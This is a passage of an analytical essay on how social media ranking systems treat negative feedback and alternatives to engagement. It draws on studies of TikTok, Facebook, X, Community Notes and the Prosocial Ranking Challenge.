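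Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 tests across cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of them. Next, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their clones continued to reject it. The returning accounts saw significantly more of the topic in 11 of 15 runs if they had skipped it before, and in 5 of 15 if they had used "Not Interested".

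Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but it could equally be a recommender responding appropriately to someone who has changed their mind. To show that TikTok had retained the old interest, they would need to compare the returning accounts with new accounts that had just started watching the topic.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audit findings are hard to reproduce and hold only for a short time. It also describes earlier research that found TikTok's explanations for its recommendations were often generic or referred to things the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video. Auditors therefore can't rely on those explanations to identify which signal put a video in the feed.

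### Facebook's ranking failure of 2021–22

A system can also detect a signal correctly and then fail to act on it. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook was supposed to demote posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared misinformation, but these posts were getting up to 30% more views worldwide. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal report, says that Facebook also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Engineers fixed the problem on 11 March 2022.

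The fix took about five months because the engineers couldn't find the cause. The first surge faded after a few weeks, and others came and went. The bug dated from 2019 but had caused no noticeable trouble until October 2021, so a search of recent code changes would probably have missed it. Neither the internal report, as The Verge describes it, nor Meta's statement explains what the bug was or what triggered it.

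Some coverage went further than the evidence. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, writes that Facebook promoted the posts it meant to demote, but views could have risen by 30% without any promotion. If demotion normally halves a post's views and it stops working for three posts in ten, total views of such posts rise by 30%. The internal report also said that as many as half of all News Feed views were exposed to potential "integrity risks". This seems to mean views that the bug could have affected, and it doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

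Meta confirmed the bug but played down its effects. It said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, that these coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and that there was no meaningful long-term impact. Overall metrics can change only slightly even when views of the affected posts rise sharply. If demoted posts make up 1% of all views, a 30% rise in their views adds only 0.3% to the total.

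Massachi asked The Verge how the public would know about such a fault. Facebook's staff could have detected this one sooner by exempting a small random sample of posts from demotion and comparing their views with those of similar demoted posts. When demotion works, the exempt posts get more views. If the gap closes, demotion has stopped working, even if nobody yet knows why. The check would show some people posts that Facebook would otherwise have demoted. It also wouldn't have found the bug in 2019, when demotion still seemed to work.

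## Making negative feedback count correctly

If a feed treats objections as approval, engineers can correct the inputs to the engagement formula without replacing it. They can predict and weight disapproval separately, and stop counting attention to a post as approval when the user objects to it. This takes less work than changing what the system optimises for. But if reports reliably lower a post's rank, people have a reason to file false ones.

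### Predicting dislike as a separate action

The basic fix is to predict how likely a user is to object to a post and include that prediction as a separate negative term in the scoring formula, as X does. The model learns from everyone who has hidden, reported or dismissed similar posts, so it can lower a post's score even for someone who has never done any of these.

Facebook tested a model of this kind, called p(dislike), which learned partly from clicks on the small X in the corner of each post. According to the 2022 internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, or once for every 200. Using the model in ranking still made a difference compared with a control group:

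| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Post was "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Post helps people understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Post leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

The survey results are more convincing, because a model trained on clicks will naturally reduce the kind of post that people click away but won't necessarily improve their answers to a separate question. The summary omits the length of the test, the effect on retention, and whether the percentages are relative. If they are, a "worth your time" share of 40% would have risen to 41.3%.

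Under the equal-contribution rule that Twitter started with, a signal this rare would need 200 times the weight of the positive one.

A weight set this way is right only for a particular button design. Suppose a platform moves "not interested" out of a menu and people press it ten times as often. After retraining, the predicted chance of a press also rises about tenfold. At the old weight, the term then lowers the average score by about ten times as much, even though people are no unhappier with their feeds, so the engineers would have to cut the weight.

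### Withdrawing credit when a report follows

A ranking score with a dislike term still counts an objector's attention in the post's favour. Engineers can prevent this by changing the training data so that a view or reply counts as positive only if the same person doesn't go on to report, block or dismiss the item. The model then predicts only replies that aren't followed by an objection. The viewer's history needs the same correction, because it also influences what the system recommends next.

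Cancelling the replies of people who also report a post would probably do little to its score. The disputed claim from earlier had a 3% chance of a reply, a 0.03% chance of a report and a score of 0.085. Even if everyone who reported it also replied, cancelling their replies would lower the reply probability only to 2.97% and the score by 0.0015. Nearly all the objecting replies would come from people who never press "report", and the formula would still count those replies as approval.

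Cancelling credit should matter more in a person's own history, where a single misread view can lead to more recommendations like it. TikTok may already do something like this, which would explain why "Not Interested" outweighed watching in the test by Kaplan and colleagues. But the test would have had the same result if TikTok kept the credit for watching and gave the button a larger weight. No published study seems to have tested cancellation on its own.

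An objection can also arrive long after the view it should cancel out. Some Kuaishou users flagged a video only when the app showed it to them again. If engineers wait longer before training on each view, they catch more late objections, but the model is slower to learn about new posts.

### Posts with a negative total

As mentioned earlier, X's code places posts with a negative weighted sum beneath all the others. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring*, a third-party guide to an earlier release, quotes the function that does this. Let *s* be the weighted sum, *N* the combined size of the negative weights, *W* the combined size of all the weights and *c* a small constant. Then:

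if *s* is zero or more: new score = *s* + *c*

if *s* is negative: new score = *c* × (*s* + *N*) ÷ *W*

The guide doesn't define the constants, so these meanings are inferred from their names in the code. If they are right, the worst possible sum is −*N*, which gives a new score of 0. Because *N* is smaller than *W*, every negative sum gives a score below *c*, and every other sum gives a score of at least *c*.

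The table uses the four negative weights from August 2026, which add up to 367.2, and invented values of 400 for *W* and 0.001 for *c*.

| Weighted sum | New score |
|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0.001 |
| −0.065 | 0.000918 |
| −2 | 0.000913 |

Sorting by the original sums would have produced the same order. The function becomes useful in the next steps, when X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. Multiplying −2 by 0.75 gives −1.5, so the cut would have raised the post. Once all scores are positive, the cut lowers every post as intended. (It can also push a post with a barely positive sum below one with a negative sum, but neither is likely to reach the part of the feed that people see.)

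The rule has no effect on a post whose total stays above zero. The disputed claim gets 0.155 from likes and replies, so its total becomes negative only if the predicted chance of a report exceeds about 1 in 1,500. The rule's effect therefore still depends on how well the model predicts objections.

Any conclusion about negative feedback drawn from X's published code also depends on X running that code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that all 30 ranking weights in the 2025 release defaulted to 0.0, with the real values set elsewhere. The release also contained old code that the feed no longer used, which an auditor could easily mistake for a live feature. X has since published weights.

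### A threshold that limits flagged items

A larger penalty makes unwanted items rarer without saying how rare. De Toni and colleagues use a statistical method called *conformal risk control* to set an explicit limit on the share of recommendations that people flag. It works on top of an existing recommender, with no retraining:

1. For each user, drop every item that scores below a threshold λ, and recommend the top *k* of those that remain.
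2. Take *n* users whose data played no part in training, and work out what share of each person's list they flagged. The average of these shares is R̂(λ).
3. Choose a maximum acceptable share, α, and use the lowest threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The expected share of flagged items in a new user's list is then at most α. The left-hand side is the average flagged share after adding an imaginary user who flags everything. We assume this worst case because we don't know what the new user will flag.

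With a limit of 1% and 999 held-out users, the threshold has to bring the observed average down to about 0.9%. With 99 users, the average has to be zero, and with fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies. People flag so little of what they see that a useful limit will often be as low as 0.05%, which would require at least 1,999 users.

The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. New users must be *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, which roughly means they come from the same population and use the service under the same conditions. The risk must also never rise as the threshold gets stricter.

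De Toni and colleagues argue that the second assumption holds because removing items can't add unwanted ones. But their measure of risk is a share, which can rise when harmless items are removed. If a list of ten has one flagged item and the threshold removes five of the others, the flagged share doubles from 10% to 20%. In a footnote on a related difficulty, they give a standard remedy, which is to assign each threshold the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but removes more items.

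This case is quite likely if the score predicts engagement, because the unwanted item may have the highest score. De Toni and colleagues construct a four-item example in which the only threshold that meets the limit removes every item.

They fill the gaps with videos that the person has already watched for some minimum share of their length and not flagged. The guarantee then also assumes that nobody flags such a video the second time. That is nearly true on Kuaishou, where people flagged about 0.1% of repeated videos for the first time on the second viewing.

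De Toni and colleagues tested the method on Kuaishou data from 5,657 users and about 118,000 videos, with lists of 20 and four different scoring models. The share of flagged videos stayed within the chosen limit for all four models. Removing videos without replacing them usually cut more than necessary and made the rankings much worse. Replacing them did less damage, though either way people missed some new videos that would have interested them. The method exceeded the limit when the replacements included videos that people had skipped immediately, but requiring replacements to have some watch time fixed this.

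Oddly, the two models that learned from flags had to replace more items than the two that ignored them. De Toni and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of flags in the data. Facebook's model did help even though its flags were similarly scarce, perhaps because Facebook had far more data.

The guarantee limits only an average, so a 1% limit allows one person in 100 to flag everything they are shown if the other 99 flag nothing. It also counts flags rather than harm, so someone who never flags anything contributes zero risk, whatever they see. De Toni and colleagues excluded such people from their data.

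People who flag a lot disproportionately affect the shared threshold, so others lose more videos than their own limit would require. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting each person's threshold from their own history. By the formula above, a 1% limit would take at least 99 past lists per person.

They also assume that people's dislikes stay the same, and they recommend updating the threshold as new data arrive. The tests replayed old records from one app, so they can't show how people would react to a feed that keeps bringing back videos they have already watched.

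### Correcting for who answers surveys

Surveys can collect objections from people who never press a button, but only if they answer. Yu and colleagues describe how TikTok tries to correct for this. Some surveys in its feed ask whether people liked a video they have just watched, and others ask whether it is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. TikTok trains a model to predict answers such as "I don't like it" or a complaint about sexual content, and adds these predictions, each with its own weight, to a video's ranking score.

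Some people are much keener to answer than others, and the two groups may object to different things. A second model therefore predicts how likely each person is to submit an answer. When TikTok trains the first model, it weights every answer by 1 divided by that probability, a technique known as inverse propensity weighting. An invented example shows the effect:

| Group | People who saw the survey | Answers | Answers calling the video unsuitable | Weight of each answer |
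|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 1,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 |
| Reluctant | 1,000 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 50 |

Of the 220 people who answered, 26 called the video unsuitable, an unweighted share of about 12%. Weighting raises the share to 20%, which is right if the people who answered are typical of their groups. But the weighted estimate is less stable. If one more reluctant person had objected, it would have risen to 22.5%.

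The correction improved the model's predictions. Yu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen objection higher than a randomly chosen answer without one. For the survey on whether people liked a video, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766. In the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855.

In live tests, the share of answers that complained of sexual content fell by 1.44%, and the share that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. When Yu and colleagues weighted the test answers in the same way, the share that complained of sexual content fell by 3.9%. This larger figure relies on the same predictions of who will answer as the correction does, so it isn't an independent check.

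After TikTok launched the whole survey system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Those figures suggest that the survey model also reduced objections outside the surveys, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the weighting. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error.

Weighting assumes that people with the same predicted chance of answering hold similar views whether or not they answer. If people mostly answer when a video disgusts them, the weighted results will still overstate disgust among the majority who don't answer. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people answer at random, which their method doesn't address.

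### When people report in bad faith

All these methods assume that objections are sincere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that Twitter users reported and dismissed posts to benefit themselves, their accounts or a cause. A group may be able to bury a legitimate post by coordinating its reports, a tactic often called *brigading*.

Small accounts are the easiest targets for coordinated reporting. Suppose a platform demotes any post that more than 1 in 1,000 viewers report. A group of 30 people could get a post with 20,000 views demoted, since that takes only 21 reports, but not a post with 5 million views, which would take 5,001.

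Some platforms cap the effect of reports or give less weight to reports from people who file them often. If at most 20 reports on a post can count, a group of 200 has no more influence than a group of 20. But a scam that 5,000 people independently report then looks no worse than a post that annoyed 20. The second method also hurts people who report often for good reason, such as someone facing a harassment campaign.

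Platforms have also explored trust scores for individual users. A simple version might use the share of a person's past reports that moderators upheld. Reports from people with high scores could lower a post immediately, while the rest would go to human review. The scores can also help identify groups that report together. New users have no record, though, and patient attackers can build one by reporting obvious spam. If moderators wrongly reject complaints about a kind of abuse they don't recognise, the people who suffer it will also lose influence over later decisions.

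Human reviewers can catch false complaints that the scores miss by reading the post, but review is slow and expensive. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its limited number of reviewers should see first, so a flood of false reports could delay the review of genuine ones. Waiting for review before demoting a reported post lets harmful posts keep spreading, but demoting posts first lets attackers suppress legitimate ones, at least temporarily.

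Another approach counts objections only if they come from people who usually disagree or behave differently. Facebook found in 2022 that negative reactions from a diverse set of people, added up for each account, identified low-quality content. Using them improved answers to questions such as "is this high quality" by more than 2%. Such a measure would reduce the effect of a brigade from one political camp, but also of honest complaints about abuse that only one community can recognise, for example because the abuse uses that community's slang.

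The strictest defence is to lower a post's ranking only in the feed of the person who objected to it, which is how Social Media Today describes X's system. People who coordinate their reports could then change only their own feeds. But a report of a scam would protect only the person who made it, and only after they had seen the scam. According to a talk summary from the engineering conference @Scale, Facebook instead looked for trends across users' reports, by region, type of content and method of attack, to find new kinds of spam that its automated systems had missed.

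Comments in X's code describe something in between, with reports mainly affecting recommendations to similar users. X counts a report for ranking only if the post appeared in the reporter's home feed. This makes brigading harder, but it also means that someone who follows a friend's link to a post revealing their own home address can't lower the post's rank by reporting it, although moderators may still remove it.

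Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for how well any of these defences works. Measuring that would require a reliable way to tell false reports from sincere ones, and a platform with such a method could simply discard the false reports.

### Why so few people use the controls

Brigades matter partly because few other people send feedback. Most of the platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said only a few per cent of their users used any ranking control apart from following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

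The effort of finding and using the buttons explains some of this. Young users found changing their notification settings "overwhelming", according to internal Meta documents from 2022. The benefit is also hard to see, because one press changes only a few recommendations among hundreds. Even the most effective button in Mozilla's experiment prevented fewer than half of the bad recommendations. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed Twitter's heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by spending a little time training the algorithm.

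Defaults strongly affect how many people use a setting. A 2021 Meta document, quoted in a court case, compared two versions of an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Neither figure measures how many people wanted like counts hidden, because in both cases many probably never looked at the setting.

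A platform can't use defaults in the same way to get more dislikes, since it can't object to a post on someone's behalf. But it can make objecting easier by introducing the controls when people join, prompting users to try them during a session or putting a button on every post. One platform at the workshop reported that such measures raised participation up to tenfold.

Some participants hoped that an AI assistant would let people describe in their own words what they wanted to see. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

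Even a tenfold increase in button presses would leave most objections unrecorded, and the people who press the buttons may differ from those who don't. A dislike model trained on their feedback could work well for them but badly for everyone else. To check, a platform can survey a random sample of people who never use the controls, asking about posts the model ranked high and low. If their answers don't match the model's predictions, collecting more clicks from the same few people won't help.

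## Changing what the ranking aims at

Even if a feed counted every report and dislike correctly, it would still be optimised for engagement. To change that aim, a platform can rank posts by how people would answer a survey about them, by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of them, or by what the posts contain. It can also show some items at random, which doesn't change the aim but gives the models less one-sided data.

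### Predicting survey answers

Platforms can train a model on a small sample of survey answers, as TikTok does, and use it to predict the answers for every other item. Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that predicting someone's survey answer takes the same technology as predicting a click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues said they already used surveys this way.

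TikTok's survey models are used mainly to detect objections, while Meta's are used to detect approval. In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Facebook Reels, a short-video feed. Every day, Meta asks viewers in a random share of sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It groups the answers into two classes and weights them to correct for who gets the question and who replies. It then trains a small model whose inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions. A few thousand answers a day would be far too few to train a large model from scratch, but enough to train a small one to reinterpret predictions of likes and watch time.

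The result is a probability that the viewer would call the video a good match. Meta adds it to the scoring formula's inputs, giving likely matches a modest boost and demoting unlikely ones. Meta also uses it earlier, when choosing which videos to rank.

Meta compared the model with its previous rule for guessing interests:

| Measure | Previous rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that were right (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
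| Predicted matches that really were matches (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were matches. Guessing "no match" every time would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the previous rule. The survey model beats that by ten percentage points, though more than a third of the videos it labels as matches aren't.

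In a live test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The improvement in ratings is the least surprising result, because Meta trained the model to predict them. Meta also reports better retention, but its post doesn't give the size of that improvement, the length of the test or the uncertainty in the figures.

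### Asking people whether they will come back

In 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta published *Retentive Relevance*, a more detailed test of a different survey question. They asked viewers of a large video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and similar numbers for two older questions, which asked whether a video matched the person's interests and whether it was worth their time.

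They then tried to predict who would watch videos again the next day. The baseline model used each person's activity over the previous 28 days, their activity that day and their response to the video. The table shows what one survey answer added to the predictions.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
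| "Worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. This seems to conflict with Meta's report that the Reels model, which uses the interest question, improved retention. The two findings can both be true, because a person's answer about one video may not help much in predicting whether they return the next day, even if a feed with many more videos that interest people brings them back more often.

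A person's answer could also predict their return without the video having caused it. For example, someone who opens the app every morning might answer "very likely" about almost any decent video. The activity data in the baseline should remove some of this effect but probably not all of it, so the important step was testing the question in a live ranking.

For that test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate *p*, the probability that a viewer would give a favourable answer, and adjusted the existing score:

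- If *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus.
- If *p* is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − *p*), where β sets the strength of the demotion.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

With β at 0.5, a video with a *p* of 0.30 loses 0.04 and one with a *p* of 0.10 loses 0.14. The thresholds reflect different tolerances for error. Bakhshi and colleagues required 80% precision for the bonus but only 60% for the demotion, which means that up to four in ten demotions could hit videos the viewer would have rated favourably. (They left neutral answers out of the training data.)

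These are some of the changes after 14 days:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper labels the changes as both percentages and percentage points. Percentages seem more likely, since sessions per user is a count. If so, the new ranking produced three extra sessions for every 10,000. A service with a billion sessions a day would gain 300,000, which may well matter to the company, though no user would notice. The fall in objections is larger and much more certain.

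Bakhshi and colleagues say that 14 days is too short to establish longer-run value, and their results table includes only statistically significant changes. The test is still useful because retention rose while negative feedback fell. An older Facebook test also found a benefit that the survey didn't measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking political content partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days in 2020.

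All these results come from companies testing their own products. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, and a company has little reason to publish the survey questions that failed.

The predictions can also be weak. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's survey answers. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, the top post among 1,000 would be only 0.65 standard deviations better than average by those answers, compared with 3.24 for a perfect predictor. Noise in the answers explains some of this. If people's answers had a correlation of only 0.5 with their settled opinions, the same predictions would have a correlation of 0.4 with those opinions, and the top post would be about 1.3 standard deviations better than average. Several platforms also found that one model could work well for some subjects or users and badly for others,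 so predictions about politics, for example, may be worse than the average suggests.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

A second approach, *bridging-based ranking*, favours items that win approval from people who normally disagree. A partisan insult may collect thousands of likes from one side, but it gains little in the ranking if the other side dislikes it.

Community Notes is the best-documented example. In Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, Twitter staff set out the model they used to choose notes. Birdwatch was the system's original name. Its first version displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which a large enough group could manage alone. The replacement predicts how each person will rate each note:

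predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. (As *Community Notes by X* explains, the later option "somewhat helpful" counts as 0.5.) The terms are:

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two match and negative if they clash.
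- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after the other terms have explained what they can. X uses this number as the note's score.

The algorithm infers which side a rater is on from the ratings alone. It takes a large, mostly empty grid of raters and notes and computes the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. If two groups keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, the algorithm places them at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale.

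Suppose 19 in 20 raters are left-wing, with a viewpoint of −1, and the rest are right-wing, with a viewpoint of +1. Suppose also that μ is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from the left | 90% | 80% |
| "Helpful" from the right | 10% | 70% |
| "Helpful" overall | 86% | 79.5% |
| Viewpoint of the note, *f*ₙ | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| Score of the note, *i*ₙ | 0 | 0.25 |

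The old rule would have displayed Note A and rejected Note B. The new model attributes all of Note A's popularity on the left to its viewpoint and gives it a score of zero, while Note B scores well. Adding more left-wing raters with the same opinions would raise Note A's overall percentage but not its score.

Wojcik and colleagues found that survey respondents across the political spectrum considered the chosen notes helpful, and that the new method did better than the old rule. Something similar may hold for ordinary posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook study of comment ranking, which found that content engaging a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content engaging people of one political leaning.

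Ranking by agreement between opposing groups has its own bias, though. An accurate report of corruption in one party may please only the other party. With fact-checks, a lack of agreement is tolerable because the post stays up without a note, but in a feed the same rule would rank the report itself lower.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Until recently, hardly anyone outside the companies had tested alternative rankings on real feeds for more than a few days. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking algorithms for six months around the 2024 US election. Three came from a competition they ran, and two were their own. A browser extension applied the algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people, with a control group on the normal feeds.

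The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts that software rates as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
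| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Lower, not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 points a year in the US over recent decades, so the reduction is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of that rise. It is less than a third of the 5.4-point average effect in a recent review of other methods for reducing polarisation, although many of those were one-off exercises whose effects may not last.

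The evidence for the fall is moderate. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and the overall polarisation result was significant only at the usual 5% level. All five estimates point the same way, but they share a control group, which could have skewed them all if it was unusual. Chance is a less likely explanation because a separate experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), which ranked hostile political posts lower on X for ten days, narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points.

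The algorithms reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume its current ranking is the best one for business. Extra time doesn't necessarily benefit users, who may have had to scroll further to find what they wanted. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five algorithms to the Community Notes idea, significantly reduced time on X.

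People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced ones people valued. So one of the two algorithms that clearly reduced polarisation also worsened people's experience of the feed.

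The trial covered only desktop browsers, though most people use social media on phones, and it couldn't measure how publishers would respond if everyone's feed changed. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects from a platform-wide change. That is plausible because publishers would have a reason to write different posts, but they would also have a reason to learn what the software wrongly rates as compassionate.

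### Letting people choose the values

All five of those algorithms reflected the researchers' aims. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, published in final form in 2026, describes a method that lets each user set the aim instead. A language model, GPT-4o, scores every post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 basic values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weighted sum of a post's scores determines its place in the feed. If someone sets "caring" to 1, "wealth" to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 4 on both caring and wealth gets 4 − 2 = 2.

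The language model was a reasonable judge. Its scores differed from the average of several human raters by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a typical individual rater.

Two experiments tested whether people could see the difference in their own X feeds. In the first, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. They correctly told which was which in 76.1% of trials. Accuracy was 89.7% for "caring" but 47.1%, no better than guessing, for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

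In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They correctly identified their feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider and 61.5% if they had changed more. Guessing alone would give 50%, so these figures overstate how often people recognised their feed. If people either recognise a feed or guess at random, 61.5% means they recognised it in only about 23% of trials.

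People may not want to read a feed that reflects the values they chose. The experiments lasted a single session and didn't measure whether people preferred the new feeds. People's slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their answers to a questionnaire about their values, perhaps because someone who values tradition in life doesn't necessarily want to read about it. People also may not use the sliders, since few use existing controls and setting 19 sliders takes more effort than pressing a "not interested" button.

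### Asking a language model which post is worse

Language models can also rank harmful posts lower without any input from the user. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, gave a model two items at a time and asked which was more harmful. An item got a point each time the model picked it, and neither got a point if both seemed harmless. They then sorted the items from fewest points to most, which put the most harmful ones last.

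With this approach, a platform could describe a new kind of harm in words, or give a few examples, without first labelling thousands of posts. But it needs a request for each pair of posts. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs, and the 50 posts that X selects for one feed would have 1,225. Scoring each of those 50 posts once would take only 50 requests.

Oak and colleagues tested the method on simulated lists of 20 items, with no real users, mainly using GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. In lists where 10% of the items were harmful, they report that the share of harmless items among the first five rose from 70.5% to 90.5%. The starting figure is puzzling, because it should be about 90% in a randomly ordered list. For lists where half the items were harmful, they report a starting figure of 74.8%, where chance would give 50%. Without an explanation for these starting figures, the size of the improvement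 is hard to trust. The comparison with existing tools may be sounder, since all the methods worked on the same lists. OpenAI's moderation tool reached 83% on the first set, below the language model's 90.5%.

### Showing some items at random

Better aims don't help much if the model still learns only from what the system chose to show. Engineers can weaken this feedback loop by showing some items at random and recording each item's chance of being shown. They can then divide each logged action by that chance, which is the inverse propensity weighting that TikTok uses for survey answers.

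Suppose a system shows each viewer one of two videos, a clip or a documentary. It usually shows the clip to enthusiasts, who like most videos, and the documentary to casual viewers, who like few. One time in ten it does the opposite.

| Viewers | Video | Chance of being shown | Times shown | Likes | Likes ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 enthusiasts | Clip | 0.9 | 900 | 360 | 400 |
| 1,000 enthusiasts | Documentary | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
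| 1,000 casual viewers | Clip | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 casual viewers | Documentary | 0.9 | 900 | 180 | 200 |

In the raw log, the clip gets 370 likes from 1,000 showings (37%) and the documentary gets 230 from 1,000 (23%). A system retrained on those rates would show the clip even more, even though both groups like the documentary better. By the weighted estimates, if all 2,000 people saw both videos, the clip would get 500 likes (25%) and the documentary would get 700 (35%).

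Without the random showings, no enthusiast would have seen the documentary and no casual viewer would have seen the clip, so there would be no responses from those viewers to weight. A model that distinguished enthusiasts from casual viewers would avoid the mistake in this example, but it would still have to extrapolate each group's response to the video that group never saw.

The estimates become unstable if the random share is small. At one showing in 100, only ten enthusiasts would see the documentary and five would like it, so each like would count as 100. One more like would raise its estimated rate from 35% to 40%. Engineers often limit extreme weights to reduce this instability, as Bakhshi and colleagues did with their survey answers, and accept some bias. A larger random share gives steadier estimates but shows people more posts that were ranked low for good reason.

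The method also doesn't address what the actions mean. If the log contained angry replies instead of likes, the method would accurately estimate how many angry replies each video would get from everyone.

### These are proxies too

Any replacement for engagement is also something a platform can measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. When a platform ranks by survey answers, the wording of the questions determines what the feed aims at. Bakhshi and colleagues compared answers to their three questions about the same kinds of video. The correlation between "likely to return" and "worth your time" averaged 0.69 for subjects such as learning and DIY, but 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities and fashion. Switching questions would therefore change some parts of a feed more than others. The question about returning is also closest to the company's commercial interest. Someone who can't stop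 watching gambling videos might truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing they could stop.

Random surveys are harder to game than buttons, because a group can't arrange to receive the question. Agreement scores also offer some protection, since a group that always votes together mostly reveals its viewpoint to the algorithm. Still, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*, a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to rate a note on the channel's own X post as "not helpful". As with trust scores, a patient group could build up a false record by rating notes as if its members disagreed, before voting together.

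Creators can copy whatever kind of post the model currently overrates, without tampering with the survey or the ratings. A platform can watch for this by continuing to survey random viewers about the posts its model ranks highest. If the real answers become less favourable while the predicted ones stay high, creators may have learned to exploit the model's errors, or the model may be out of date.

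Someone also has to choose the ranking's goals. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers and expert judges chose goals such as less hostility between parties, and participants liked their feeds slightly less as a result. Letting users choose avoids that problem but carries the same echo-chamber risk as the alternative timeline that Milli and colleagues tested. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how much users can raise or lower the weight of any value, but then whoever sets the limits makes part of the decision.

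Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who spoke to Hendrix alongside Stray, argues that keeping engagement as the aim is also a choice, and that there is nothing natural about ranking political and health posts by it. Engagement ranking seems to favour some values over others. In the feeds X had ranked for participants in the slider experiment, pleasure and novelty were the two most strongly expressed values.
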